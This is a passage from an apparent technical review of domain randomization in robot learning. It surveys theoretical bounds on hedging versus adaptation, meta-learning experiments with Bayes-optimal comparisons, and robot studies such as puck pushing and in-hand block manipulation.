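A policy that has memory but still hedges has the same problem. If it loses a fixed amount of reward per step in some environment by hedging, its total loss eventually exceeds the bound. So in a long enough episode, the ideal policy must adapt unless a single strategy is nearly best in every environment. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect adaptation from domain randomization, but it depends on several conditions.

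### When the guarantee fails

Mistakes must be reversible, and a finite diameter $D$ ensures that they are. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the robot starts by choosing one of $M$ actions. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the others lead to 0, but the right action differs between environments. Memory is useless because the robot learns about its environment only after it is stuck with its choice. Choosing at random loses about $(1-1/M)H$, and no policy loses less on average. A simulator that ends the episode when a robot falls also makes mistakes irreversible.

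Safety limits, such as a cap on collisions, raise a related problem. *SPiDR* (2025) points out that a policy that respects such a limit on average over the randomized environments may still exceed it in the real world.

The real environment must also belong to the training set, because the proof bounds the loss only in each of the $M$ training environments. If a real joint flexes and no simulated joint does, the policy may settle on a simulated environment that fits the evidence badly and act on it. But engineers use domain randomization partly in the hope that it will cover effects missing from the simulator. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider robustness to such errors a key explanation for the method's success, and leave the theory of it to future work.

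Continuous parameters need a further condition. If friction can take any value in an interval, the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero, and $MC$ is infinite. Chen and colleagues instead use the probability $p$ that a draw lands within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real environment. They assume that performance is smooth there, meaning that the ideal policy's return changes by at most $L\varepsilon$ over that distance. The bound becomes

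$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^*)\le \frac{C}{p}+L\varepsilon.$$

An example from the paper's appendix shows that even an exactly optimal policy with memory can hedge when no other environment is similar to the real one. The example has 405 environments and episodes of 100 steps. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives less than 0.25 in 404 of the environments and 1 in the last. Trying the second action even once reduces the return by more than 0.25 in each of the 404, or by over 101 in total, while the most it could add in the last environment is 50. The optimal policy therefore never tries it, and loses half of the possible return if the last environment is the real one.

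Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that $p$ will rarely be large enough in continuous problems. Suppose a draw counts as close if each parameter falls in an interval around its real value that is a tenth as wide as the parameter's range. For the 95 parameters of the puck task, drawn independently, $p$ would be $10^{-95}$. Parameters that barely affect the return can be ignored, but even if only ten matter, $p$ would be $10^{-10}$.

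### The exact optimum and a trained network

All these bounds concern the policy with the highest possible average return, which training may not find. If a trained policy's average return is $\eta$ below the best, the same argument only shows that its gap is at most $M(C+\eta)$. With 100 environments, a policy that falls 1 point short on average could lose an extra 100 points in the real environment. So the theorems can't establish that a particular network has learned to adapt, even if its training score is close to the best possible.

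The guarantee is also informative only for very long episodes. With ten environments, a diameter of 10 steps, and the unstated constant in the second bound set to 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit of $H$ only when the episode is longer than about 1.7 million steps. At the puck task's 0.04 seconds per step, that is over 18 hours, whereas an actual episode lasted four seconds. Real policies may do far better than the bound, but for short episodes the theorems give a reason to expect adaptation but no estimate of how much.

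### When one fixed controller is enough

Hedging can also be nearly optimal, and the clearest results on this come from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The cost of each step grows with the squares of the state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$. Fujinami and colleagues consider controllers of the form $u_t=Kx_t$, where the matrix $K$ is fixed. These policies have no memory, so they can hedge but cannot adapt.

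The engineer first runs $N$ experiments on the real system to estimate $A$ and $B$, along with a region of plausible values around the estimate. Domain randomization picks the $K$ with the lowest average cost over that region. Fujinami and colleagues prove that the excess cost of this $K$ over the best controller for the real system falls as $1/N$. With large amounts of data, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Certainty-equivalent control, which treats the estimate as exact, achieves the same rate. For robust control, which minimizes the worst regret over the region, their bound also falls as $1/N$ but is larger.

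A fixed controller does well here because the cost is almost flat around its minimum. One of their examples has a single state, $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$, with $a=1.05$ and a cost that weights effort a thousand times as heavily as error. If $a$ is really 1.04 or 1.06, the best controller for $a=1.05$ has a cost about 3% above the optimum. At 1.03 or 1.07 its cost is 11% to 13% above the optimum, so doubling the error in $a$ roughly quadruples the excess cost. If $a$ is above about 1.106, the controller cannot keep the system stable, and the cost is infinite.

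A fixed controller can cover a much wider range. The one designed for $a=1.8$ stabilizes the system for every value of $a$ from 0.3 to 1.8, but when $a$ is really 1.05, its control cost is about 14 times that of the best controller.

The theorem therefore requires the randomized region to be small, and its bound includes a penalty proportional to the variance of the randomized parameters. With a wide region, Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a controller that does well on average but very badly near the real system. In their simulations, domain randomization needed fewer experiments than certainty-equivalent control to stabilize a three-dimensional system, but they could not prove this advantage.

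These results are compatible with the claim that memoryless policies lose in proportion to $H$. The excess cost is an average per step, which is small when the region is small, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the run. Adaptation therefore helps more when the range is wide or the run is long.

Data from the real robot can narrow the range before training starts. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits the randomization distribution to recorded data by maximum likelihood. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The recordings must cover situations in which the parameters affect the robot's behavior. For example, recordings of a robot standing still contain little information about sliding friction. Otherwise the method can narrow the parameters only to those that fit the data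 equally well. A good fit also tightens the earlier bound, in which the factor $M$ is really one over the probability of drawing the real environment. If the fitted distribution gives the real environment a probability of at least one half, that factor is at most 2.

### Continuous control with noisy sensors

Hu and colleagues extended the theory to linear systems whose state is visible only through noisy sensors. They minimized the maximum regret instead of the average, so their result is not strictly about domain randomization. This removes the factors $M$ and $1/p$, because if some policy loses at most $C$ in every environment, the policy with the smallest maximum regret does too. They proved that its loss grows no faster than $\sqrt H$, apart from logarithms, and that no policy can guarantee slower growth. They assumed that the real system is in the set and is stable even without control,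 which again excludes irreversible failures.

The learner in the proof needs only a short window of recent observations and actions to estimate the current state, because the influence of older ones fades exponentially. The window grows only with the logarithm of $H$. But the learner uses data from the whole run to identify which system it is controlling. A robot policy with a short history window might likewise estimate the robot's speed well but have too little data to identify a parameter whose effects appear slowly.

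There is still little theory on domain randomization. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits its theoretical foundations to just three papers, by Chen et al., Fujinami et al. and Fickinger et al. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) write that all known bounds on the gap assume at least that the set of actions is finite. The linear quadratic results are an exception, since their actions are continuous. But none of these papers proves a bound for continuous, nonlinear motion such as a foot striking the ground or a finger slipping on a cube.

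## Small problems where the best possible policy is known

The theorems describe the best possible policy, and a trained network may fall short of it. For a few small problems, researchers can compute the best policy exactly and check how close a trained network comes to it.

### Coins and slot machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with the best possible policy on 14 tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had its own hidden parameters, much as each episode in a randomized simulator has its own friction. In ten tasks the network only made predictions. In one of these, it gave the probability of heads before each toss of a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best answer is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so after heads, tails, heads it is 3/5.

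The other four tasks were bandit problems, in which the network chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown average payouts and learned about a lever only by pulling it. Like the first fast step on the slippery floor, a pull can be worth making for what it reveals, even if it earns less on average.

The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and learned only from their prediction errors or rewards. After training, their predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal ones, and they earned nearly the same rewards on the bandit tasks as the optimal player. Training runs that began differently ended in the same behavior. The bandit comparison is less strict because it compared rewards rather than choices, and a network could explore at slightly different moments from the optimal player and still score about the same.

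Mikulik and colleagues also tried networks that saw only a fixed window of recent steps. Networks with short windows did much worse. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode recovered almost all of the lost performance, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

### What the memory contains

Matching behavior doesn't prove that a network tracks a belief, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails determine the exact belief. The researchers gave the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same history. They then trained small networks to translate the memory of one into that of the other, and checked whether the translated memory still produced the right output.

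Translating from the network's state to the exact belief worked well on both kinds of task. Translating in the other direction was less accurate on some tasks, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, and the counts alone can't determine which.

In the bandit tasks, the exact belief could often be decoded from an untrained network's memory about as well as from a trained network's. A large random network tends to give every history its own internal state, so a decoder may recover information that the network never uses. A decoder that reads friction from a robot policy therefore needs to be compared with one trained on an untrained network.

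Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, estimated the mutual information between a network's memory and the exact belief as the network learned to act. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one contains about the other. In one task, the network saw at the start which way to turn at the end of a 50-step corridor, and had to remember it. Mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. In four other versions of the tasks, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information earned the maximum return in the corridor task. LSTMs struggled in that task, and their memories held less information about the belief than those of other recurrent networks.

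Much of this information concerned the state rather than the environment. The corridor task has 102 possible states, or 6.67 bits, of which one bit is the direction of the turn and the rest is the network's position. A task closer to domain randomization put a walker on a mountain, facing one of four directions that it couldn't observe. "Forward" could therefore be a different direction in each episode, and the only clue was a noisy altitude reading. The return rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, although this too included information about position.

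The researchers then added randomly drifting quantities that had no effect on the task, along with noisy readings of them. During training, the amount of information about these quantities in the policy's memory fell. Similarly, a decoder may fail to find friction in a robot policy's memory because friction makes little difference to the best action.

### How many environments are enough

Mikulik and colleagues drew new parameters for every episode. A network trained on a limited set of tasks could memorize them all instead of learning to adapt. The OpenAI researchers who trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube hypothesized that a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for each of a very large number of environments, so it has to learn a general way to adapt. Experiments with a known number of training tasks can test this.

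In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, which can look back over a whole sequence of inputs, on linear regression tasks. Each task had eight hidden weights $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ with outputs $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and predicted the output for each new input. All training sequences came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

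The researchers compared the network with two exact solutions. One assumes that only the $M$ training tasks exist. It gives each of them a probability and averages their weights:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal when the weights can be anything in the bell-shaped distribution that produced the training tasks.

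With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorizing solution and did poorly on new tasks. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold number of tasks, training on more data made the network more like the memorizing solution. Above it, more data made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one. It only roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32.

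Below the threshold, however, the network was still adapting within each episode rather than hedging, because it used the examples to identify which training task it faced. It adapted to new environments only above the threshold.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a stage without adaptation. They made each task from pictures of handwritten digits by applying a random transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels. When trained on few tasks, the network answered correctly from the first picture and didn't improve with further examples, presumably because it could identify the transformation from a single scrambled picture. With more tasks, it improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from training. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones from examples. A transformer that had trained only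 on digits classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after seeing 99 examples, compared with 28% for an LSTM. Across several types of network, memory size predicted success better than the number of parameters did.

Variety also made training harder. In one run the error barely moved for about 35,000 steps before it suddenly dropped, and adding tasks lengthened this plateau. With too many tasks, the network was still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau, and using the same label order for part of each batch removed it, because the network could start with an easier problem. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also starts with narrow ranges, which make training easier. A policy that hasn't adapted under wide randomization may need more training.

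### A race between two solutions

Some results from Raventós and colleagues fit the idea that limited capacity forces a general solution. Enlarging the small network raised its threshold, as expected if a larger network can memorize more. But widening the larger network did not change its threshold.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested the idea directly with a network that saw 100 labelled items and then one of them again without its label. The network could either recall the label from training or find the matching item in the sequence. It switched from recall to matching when training included about 10,000 different items. The two solutions developed in largely separate parts of the network, and the outcome depended on which developed first, not on whether the network had run out of capacity to memorize.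 As recall improved, the network made fewer errors from which it could learn to match. With more items, recall developed more slowly, which gave matching time to develop. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different solutions, but rarely with a mixture of the two.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that learning speed and capacity set separate thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences in which each state depended only on the one before it, according to a set of transition probabilities. With fewer than about 94 sets, the transformer learned to recognize which set had produced a sequence. Above that number, it first learned to count the transitions in the sequence, which also works for new sets. The threshold roughly doubled when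 the researchers slowed the learning of the counting solution, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling part of the network which set was in use.

Between 94 and about 7,000 sets, the general solution was temporary, and with enough further training the network went back to recognizing the training sets. The time this took grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of sets, and the researchers estimated the upper threshold by extrapolating this curve. They think that above it the network lacks the capacity to store the sets, so it keeps the general solution indefinitely. On this evidence, OpenAI's hypothesis is about half right. Networks can learn to adapt to new environments even when trained on far fewer environments than they could memorize, but limited capacity may determine whether they keep that ability.

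Other researchers explain the return to memorization without competition between circuits. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A general rule is simpler, but a memorized one fits the training tasks better, and as training data accumulate, the better fit eventually outweighs the extra complexity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the regression task. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) derived temporary generalization in models that can't form separate circuits, so competition between circuits can't be the only cause.

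The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and the range of directions they covered. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks inside that range but failed outside it. They began to succeed outside it when the range reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of layers. Similarly, training a robot on more friction values between 0.5 and 0.6 may do little to help it walk on ice.

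### From small tasks to robots

The clearest lesson for robotics comes from the bandit problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning can train a network to explore and adapt almost optimally without any built-in mechanism for tracking beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues expect this only when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they caution that both conditions may fail in more complex tasks.

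The thresholds are harder to apply to Peng and colleagues' puck task, which had roughly a million training episodes, nearly all with different physics. That is far above every threshold here, and memorizing individual environments would help a policy little because they rarely repeat. But if the environments all call for much the same action, adapting wouldn't help either.

Hedging also works poorly on the small tasks. In the regression task, a network that ignored the examples could do no better than always predicting zero. Its average squared error would be 8.25, of which only 0.25 is unavoidable noise. On the slippery floor, by contrast, walking slowly earned 4 points, compared with 7 for the informed policy. Hedging may work similarly well for robot policies, which would leave less reward to gain from learning to adapt.

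Evidence is also easy to get in these tasks. In the prediction tasks, the network receives it whatever it does, and in the bandits a bad pull uses up only one turn. Neither kind of task has a failure, like a fall, that ends the episode. Maximizing the average return takes no account of risk, but the altered training methods in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) made agents sensitive to it.

Randomized physics may also leave little for memory to infer. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) simulated an object that a hidden force pulled towards one of four corners, and measured how much knowing the corner would help predict the next step. The object's position and velocity already gave strong clues to the corner, so the benefit was only about 11% of what it would have been without those clues. Resetting position and velocity every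 ten steps erased much of this evidence and made knowing the corner about four times as useful. The study used random actions and trained no policies, but a robot's current motion could similarly leave little for memory to add.

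## Early robot experiments with randomized images and physics

Robotics researchers used domain randomization a few years before the exact comparisons on coins and slot machines. They mainly wanted policies that worked on real robots, so they measured success and seldom tested whether a policy was hedging or adapting. Some of their results are relevant to that question, but the best-known ones are weaker evidence of adaptation than they first appear to be.

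### Learning to ignore appearance

Sadeghi and Levine's drone had a memoryless policy that chose its direction from the current camera image alone. Its network divided the image into a 41-by-41 grid and predicted how much reward the drone would collect by flying towards each cell. The drone then flew at constant speed towards the cell with the highest predicted reward. It trained in nine simulated hallways with random wall textures, including wood, carpet and stone.

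In one real building, the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or about 27 metres per collision. In another, with narrower hallways, glossy walls and stronger air currents, it flew about 14 metres per collision. A simpler controller, which only predicted whether an obstacle was within a metre, flew about 12 metres per collision in the first building and 8 in the second. Both controllers had trained on randomized images, so comparing them shows the benefit of reinforcement learning but doesn't show whether randomization helped.

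To test whether randomization helped, Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to mark the open space in hallway images, then tested them on 620 real photographs. A network trained with random textures and lighting did better than networks trained in the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of a hallway in one of the photographed buildings, so variety in the training images helped more than realism.

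Tobin and colleagues trained object detectors on deliberately unrealistic simulated images, in which tables and objects had flat colours, gradients or checkerboard patterns. The detectors estimated the position of an object on a table, such as a cone or a cube, from one webcam image. Their average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot arm guided by two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 out of 40 attempts, often among clutter.

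Accuracy fell sharply when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. A detector trained on images with no other objects on the table was off by 7.2 centimetres when such objects were present, compared with 1.8 centimetres for the full method. The detector had learned to ignore only the kinds of variation present in its training images. Similarly, the drone flew into a reflective glass door because none of its training hallways had one.

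In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of randomization more directly. They trained a network to estimate the state of the cube from three simultaneous camera images, then trained it again without randomizing the images. The table gives the average errors for the best of three training runs of each kind.

| Quantity | Randomized, simulated images | Randomized, real images | Not randomized, simulated images | Not randomized, real images |
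|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orientation of the cube | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position of the cube | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Angle of the top face | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

On real images, the network trained without randomization did about as badly as random guessing, which gives an average error of about 126 degrees for orientation and 90 degrees for the angle of the top face. On simulated images, it had been more accurate for both angles than the network trained with randomization.

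Randomization helped all these systems for much the same reason. Lighting and texture don't change where the wall, the cone or the cube is, so a network can ignore them without losing information it needs.

The detector isn't hedging, because a hedging policy would do better with information about which environment it was in. Giving the detector the colour of the table would hardly improve its estimate, though it might help a little, for example in explaining a shadow. The detector isn't adapting within an episode either, because the network processes each image separately and cannot use information from earlier ones.

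Later studies support this account but complicate it. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, examined the internals of networks that controlled two kinds of robot arm from camera images. When the networks received no joint readings, those trained with random visuals relied on a smaller set of more dependable visual cues and coped better with scene changes they had not met in training. Under some training conditions, however, they failed on the simulator's plain default colours, which were simpler than anything in training, so these networks had not learned to ignore appearance in general.

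Dai and colleagues also found that networks trained with random visuals relied more on their recurrent memory. The networks may have used this memory to keep track of the object the arm was reaching for when the arm blocked the camera's view, rather than to identify the lighting or textures.

Visual randomization is still used. *VIRAL* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects using camera images. Turning off all visual randomization during training lowered the success rate by 35%. The tests were run in a simulator with every randomization on, so the policy trained without visual randomization faced variations it had never seen. The drop therefore measures robustness to the simulator's variations, and the loss on a real robot could be smaller or larger.

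### Working out where the camera is

Unlike the colour of the walls, the position of the camera affects the right answer for a given image. If the camera moves to the left, an object at the same place on the table appears further to the right in the image. Tobin and colleagues varied the position of their simulated camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimetre box and also varied its angle slightly. This reduced the error for a single object from 2.0 to 1.3 centimetres, even though the real camera stayed in one place. The detector may have inferred the camera's position from the edges of the table, or it may have learned to give an estimate that was roughly right for every position. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

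A single image can be insufficient when the viewpoint changes more. Sadeghi, Toshev and colleagues (2017), in *Sim2Real View Invariant Visual Servoing by Recurrent Control*, trained a robot arm to reach for an object shown in a small picture. The camera could be almost anywhere around the table, and the controller had no information about the camera's position. The same command could move the arm left or right in the image, depending on the viewpoint, so the controller had to move the arm and use the result to choose its next movement. It received its previous command with each new image, and a recurrent network carried information from one step to the next.

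In 300 simulated trials of ten steps each, Sadeghi and colleagues compared this controller with a similar network that had no recurrent memory. With three objects on the table and viewpoints not used in training, the network without memory finished an average of 10.2 centimetres from the target, and the recurrent one 6.9 centimetres. From familiar viewpoints, the distances were 9.2 and 3.1 centimetres. Memory reduced the distance by about a third from new viewpoints and about two thirds from familiar ones.

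This is fairly good evidence of adaptation. State estimation is a less likely explanation than in most robot tasks, because the objects stayed still and the arm moved at constant speed. The recurrent controller more likely used its memory to recognize its viewpoint from its first movements than to keep track of an object hidden behind the arm, since it is hard to see why tracking hidden objects would help so much more from a familiar viewpoint. Like the regression networks trained on few tasks, it may have been partly matching what it saw to situations from training.

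The movements that revealed the viewpoint were probably not exploratory. Training used the target's known position and mainly penalized the difference between the controller's command and the correct direction, so it did little to encourage movements made just to gain information. In one real trial, the arm first moved right, away from the object, and then turned back towards it. Sadeghi and colleagues call such movements exploratory, but the first one may simply have been a wrong guess. Even a wrong guess provides information, because the camera shows its effect.

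On the real robot, the controller succeeded in 16 of 18 trials with one object and 13 of 24 with two. Retraining its visual layers on a few labelled videos raised both counts to 17, without changing the layers that controlled movement. The real trials did not include a memoryless controller, so the evidence that memory helped comes from simulation.

Adding memory to a vision system can also be difficult. Akkaya and colleagues could not read the full rotation of each face of an ordinary Rubik's cube from images taken at one moment, because the centre sticker looks the same after a quarter turn. They tried a recurrent vision network but couldn't train it to the accuracy they needed in the time available. Instead, they cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the rotation visible and wrote a program to track faces that were out of sight.

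### Pushing a puck

The question of adaptation matters more when physics is randomized, because friction and mass often affect which action is best. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters in a puck-pushing experiment and counted an attempt as a success if the puck ended up within 7 centimetres of its target. They compared a recurrent policy with a memoryless one and with a policy that saw the last eight states and actions. They also trained a memoryless policy in a simulator with fixed physics. The simulated tests all used random physics.

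| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recurrent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Eight-step window | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped the memoryless policy, which succeeded in eight of 12 real trials with it and in none of ten without it. The benefit of memory is less certain. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, but if it were no better than the memoryless policy, a lead at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The same is true of its lead over the eight-step window.

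The results in simulation are more reliable, because Peng and colleagues trained four policies of each kind and tested each in 100 episodes. The recurrent policies learned faster and finished with a higher success rate, but the memoryless ones still succeeded 83% of the time, so most of the success in this task did not require memory. The real robot also had twice as much time per attempt as the simulated robot had in training, which gave every policy more time to correct its mistakes.

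Memory could have helped the recurrent policy even if the policy did not identify the physics. Each state included the speeds of the arm and the puck with random noise added, and a policy that remembers several readings can average out some of that noise. The recurrent policy also received its previous action, which the memoryless policy did not. When a robot responds late, knowing the last command helps predict where the arm will be next.

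The eight-step window is a partial check on these explanations. It covered about a third of a second and included past actions, so it should have provided much of the benefit of averaging and of knowing the last command. It closed half the gap between the memoryless and recurrent policies in simulation but made almost no difference on the real robot. This suggests that the recurrent policy was using information from further back, perhaps about friction. However, with 12 trials of one policy and 20 of the other, the real-robot result is too imprecise to confirm this.

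Peng and colleagues then trained recurrent policies with one part of the randomization switched off at a time. On the real robot, the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.64 when the mass of the arm's links was fixed, 0.48 when the puck's friction was fixed, 0.29 when the time between actions was fixed, and 0.25 when the sensor noise was removed. Each of these policies had between 12 and 27 trials.

The two largest drops came from sensor errors and the time between actions, both of which change at every step. Past sensor errors don't help to predict the next one. The average time between actions stayed constant within an episode, but the random delay added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to the basic 40. Training with these variations probably taught the policy to avoid movements that depended on exact readings or timing, which is closer to caution than to adaptation. Friction is different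 because a policy could identify it while pushing. However, the drop when friction was fixed could equally mean that the policy had lost the ability to adapt or had lost a way of pushing that worked at any friction.

Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction and changed how the puck touched the table. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. It may have adapted by detecting the lower friction and pushing more gently, or it may have just kept watching the puck and pushed it back whenever it slid too far. The robot often made such corrections, which a policy can do without estimating the friction. Testing the memoryless policy with the same packet would have shown how much memory contributed.

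### Turning a block in a robot hand

A year later, OpenAI applied the same approach to a much harder task. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand until it matched a target orientation. After each success, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the policy reached 50 successes, dropped the block, or spent 80 seconds on one target. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew new values for the block's size and mass, the friction, the strength of the motors and other properties. The researchers also added effects that the basic simulator lacked, such as delayed commands, slack in the tendons and gaps in the motion-tracking readings.

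The researchers tested policies trained with different parts of this randomization left out, running ten real trials of each. With full randomization, the median number of successes per trial was 13. Leaving out either the random physics or the added effects reduced it to 2, and removing all randomization reduced it to 0. Leaving out the sensor noise reduced it only to 8.5, probably because the motion-tracking system was very accurate. The researchers alternated between policies during testing so that wear on the hand would affect them all about equally, which makes the comparison unusually trustworthy for so few trials.

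The improvement took much more training. Learning to turn the block in the basic simulator took about three years of simulated experience, generated in an hour and a half. Reaching the same performance with all the randomizations took about 100 years of simulated experience, generated in 50 hours.

Memory made an equally large difference. On the real hand, a recurrent policy averaged 18.8 successes and a memoryless policy averaged 4.6. To test whether memory was needed only during training, the researchers gave it to the network that predicts future rewards but not to the policy, which then averaged 4.7. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. The recurrent policy also did better than both memoryless versions in simulation, although the researchers show only one training run of each.

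The recurrent policy's ten scores varied widely: 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1. The best score among the 20 memoryless trials was 15, so six of the recurrent policy's trials fell within the memoryless range. A randomly chosen trial of the recurrent policy outscores a randomly chosen trial of the version that averaged 4.7 about 78% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Memory apparently made very long runs possible but did not prevent early failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy may have dropped the block early in some trials because it had misidentified something about the environment, but they did not test this.

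### Other reasons why memory might help

Andrychowicz and colleagues took their result as a sign that the policy may use memory to adapt to the current environment. Changes in the robot and other uses of memory would first need to be ruled out as explanations.

The recurrent and memoryless policies ran on the hand at different times, unlike the policies in the randomization tests. The hand often broke, and repairing it often changed how it behaved. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same recurrent policy in 2019, after altering the hand and the rest of the equipment, it averaged 4.0 successes instead of 18.8, slightly below the memoryless policies' score in 2018. The hand probably changed less between the 2018 trials, but nobody can say how much of the difference between the policies came from changes to the hand.

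A second problem is that the policy received no speeds, only the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to reach the target. A policy with memory can estimate speeds by comparing successive positions, so memory might have improved the results even if the block, the friction and the motors had been the same in every episode.

A brief remark in the 2018 paper is evidence against this explanation. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained recurrent and memoryless policies in the simulator without randomization. Both reached the same performance in the same time, so memory helped only when the simulator was randomized. If the recurrent policy's main advantage had been estimating speeds, it should have done better here too, because neither policy received speeds as input.

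This control compares both kinds of policy when nothing varies between episodes, and its result is evidence for adaptation. But it doesn't isolate adaptation to physics, because switching off the randomization also removed the sensor noise, delays and gaps in the readings, which memory can also help a policy handle. In the randomized simulator, for example, a fingertip marker could disappear for a second at a time, and a policy with memory could keep estimating the fingertip's position. It could also average out noise or keep track of which way a tendon was slack. These are all ways to estimate the current state from poor observations, which a policy can do without learning the weight of the block.

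The missing experiment would train policies with and without memory in a simulator that fixes the physics but keeps the noise, delays and gaps in the readings. If memory helped as much there as in the fully randomized simulator, its benefit would come from coping with poor readings. Any extra benefit when the physics also varied would be evidence that the policy was identifying the physics. OpenAI trained a recurrent policy with fixed physics for the randomization tests, but compared it only with other recurrent policies.

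The researchers could also partly recover the block's size from the recurrent policy's memory, but a network may store information that has no effect on its actions. The early results therefore make some adaptation plausible, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from it.

Memory often helped later robots too, but it was still unclear what they used it for. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) describes the first recurrent policy to make the two-legged robot Cassie walk, and says such networks infer important information that a robot cannot observe directly. That information could be speed or friction. Many earlier policies without memory had also transferred from simulation to real robots, so adaptation cannot be necessary for every successful transfer.

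In *Dexterous Functional Grasping*, Agarwal, Uppal and colleagues (2023) trained a robot hand to pick up tools in a simulator with random physics. A recurrent policy performed better and more consistently than a memoryless one. They suggest that the recurrent policy could adapt to the random physics, and that it could also infer how fast the joints were moving, which the hand has no readings for. Their comparison doesn't separate these two benefits. In *VIRAL*, policies that received a history of observations also beat one that received a single step, and longer histories helped more.

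A task gives better evidence when its best action depends strongly on a hidden property. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) used a robot arm to push a box whose centre of mass could lie to one side. Pushing such a box in the middle makes it turn. The paper randomized 17 properties, including the centre of mass, and gave the policy a history of observations. On the real robot, a slight touch was enough to reveal the off-centre weight, and the policy promptly moved the gripper across to compensate.

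Here the robot's behaviour clearly changes in response to the hidden property, but a memoryless policy might do something similar. It could see the box starting to turn, move the gripper in response, and leave it there once the box was moving straight, so the gripper's position would serve as a kind of memory. One could tell the policies apart by returning the gripper and the box to their starting positions without resetting the policy's memory. A policy that had learned where the weight was would push off-centre straight away, while a memoryless one would have to touch the box again to find out.

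## What wider randomization costs in performance

If a policy hedges, widening its randomization range should make it more cautious, so it should do worse in the standard environment than a policy trained only there. Experiments that change only the range can test this directly. But even if the policy doesn't hedge, a wider range can lower its score by making training harder or by adding environments in which every policy scores less.

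### Racing drones that slow down

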